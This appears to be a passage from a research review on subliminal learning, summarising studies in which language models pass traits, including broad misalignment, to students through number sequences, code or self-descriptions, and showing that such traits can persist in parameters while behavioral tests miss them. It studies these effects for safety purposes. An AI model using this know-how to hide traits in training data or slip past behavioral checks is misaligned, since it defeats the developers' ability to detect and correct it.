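Training with log-loss can lead a model to misidentify its developer. If 80 of every 100 self-introductions in a corpus name OpenAI, the model minimizes its loss by giving "OpenAI" a probability of 0.8 in that position, regardless of who is training it. A model from another company therefore tends to name OpenAI as its developer, repeating what an earlier chatbot correctly said about itself. Developers can correct the error in post-training, but only if they include enough examples of the right answer.

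*Just Ask* suggests that text from prominent companies' models dominates the data that others use for fine-tuning. That is plausible, but a false claim does not show whether a developer deliberately trained on a competitor's output or picked it up from the web. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also includes other kinds of mistakes, in which a model describes another model's abilities as its own or refers users to another company's documentation.

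A model that is wrong about its own identity could also fulfill different prophecies. An expert consulted by the AI Futures Project was more concerned about documents that describe a specific, named model than about stories of AI in general, because a later model might identify with the named model. A model that was wrong about which company made it might then imitate reports about a competitor's product.

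### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance with a hidden instruction to love cats. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers. Then they fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, usually about 10,000, without the instruction, and ask the student about its favorite animal.

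In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), training a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's misaligned behavior could also transfer, and that traits could pass through computer code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

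This is consistent with the zero average gradient for a model's own samples, because the student trains without the teacher's instruction, which is an extreme form of the missing-prompt problem. Hu and colleagues found that the original model's average log-loss on the teachers' numbers was 0.410 with the hidden instruction and 0.516 with its default one. They then searched for the instruction that best predicted the numbers, and in 18 of 20 attempts the instruction they found named the teacher's favorite animal.

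Their method also recovered the animal from some datasets that had not changed a student. Data can therefore carry a trait even when a student trained on it doesn't show it.

### Why the starting model matters

The theory behind the effect requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters. A model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, both initially zero, shows why. Its preference for cats is *u*, and the number it outputs is *u* + *v*. Raising the teacher's *u* by 0.10 also raises its number by 0.10. The student starts from the original parameters and trains only to copy that number. Because *u* and *v* affect the number equally, gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The student now outputs the same number as the teacher and has acquired half the teacher's preference for cats.

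A student model with different internals might output *v* − *u* instead. To raise that number by 0.10, gradient descent raises *v* by 0.05 and lowers *u* by 0.05, so the student's preference for cats weakens.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. If both models start from the same point, a small enough step toward the teacher's outputs, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only near the starting point, so it does not cover every step of a long training run or a teacher that has moved far away. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) gives evidence, from a small digit-recognition task, that the student's updates can stay aligned with the teacher's trait beyond the first step.

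The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient for transfer under certain conditions, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from teachers without the trait. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal, and the median gain among only those students.

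| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial parameters and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
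| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was statistically clear but usually weak. The median gains overstate its strength because they leave out students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the largest gains between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

### A fragile effect

Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. In their wolf experiment, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 1.0% with a very small add-on, 50.4% with a medium one and 22.0% with a large one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did produce subliminal learning by training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not necessary, but the effect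 depends on training settings.

Transfer also depends on context. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt present during fine-tuning, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and the claim that AI is superior to humans did not transfer from this kind of teacher. To overcome both limits, the study introduced a method that gives the teacher its trait by directly altering its internal activity. Transfer also occurs in models that process images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces transferred through a task involving images of numbers, and that transfer was stronger when the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

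It is also unclear what in the data carries a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, and removing that direction nearly eliminated the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network, which would explain why shuffling or paraphrasing its output destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues drew random numbers with the same frequencies as the teacher's, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

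### Successors and rival models

A successor trained from scratch and a rival company's model both have different parameters from the model that wrote the text. Hidden signals in web text should affect them much less than they affect a student in the standard experiment, especially since that student trains only on its teacher's output. The risk is greater when a developer generates data with a tuned model and then fine-tunes that model's own base model on it. Ordinary prose may also carry traits between different models more easily than numbers do. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

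In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on number sequences from its predecessor. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These rates come from three chains. The researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the rates do not describe a typical teacher.

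With the default system prompt removed, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. The researchers added each student's shift to the untouched base model. At the strongest setting, the base model mentioned owls in an average of 19% of its answers across the three chains, even without the system prompt. A test of behavior in one context can therefore miss a trait that remains in the parameters.

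*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits such as personas and beliefs mostly faded or stayed constant over repeated rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. They grew reliably only when researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, and this growth vanished when each round started from the original parameters. Training with plain log-loss on a published corpus includes no such explicit preference.

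Training on a model's statements about itself can also pass on its hidden traits. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) began with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Researchers collected its statements about itself and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on them. The original became misaligned too, at a slightly higher overall rate than the model that had written the statements. Statements from the ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

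The student might have adopted the self-description, or it might have picked up a hidden signal from a model with the same starting parameters. Training another company's model, from a different family, on the same statements would help distinguish these explanations, because that model should still be able to learn from the self-description but should miss most of a hidden signal.
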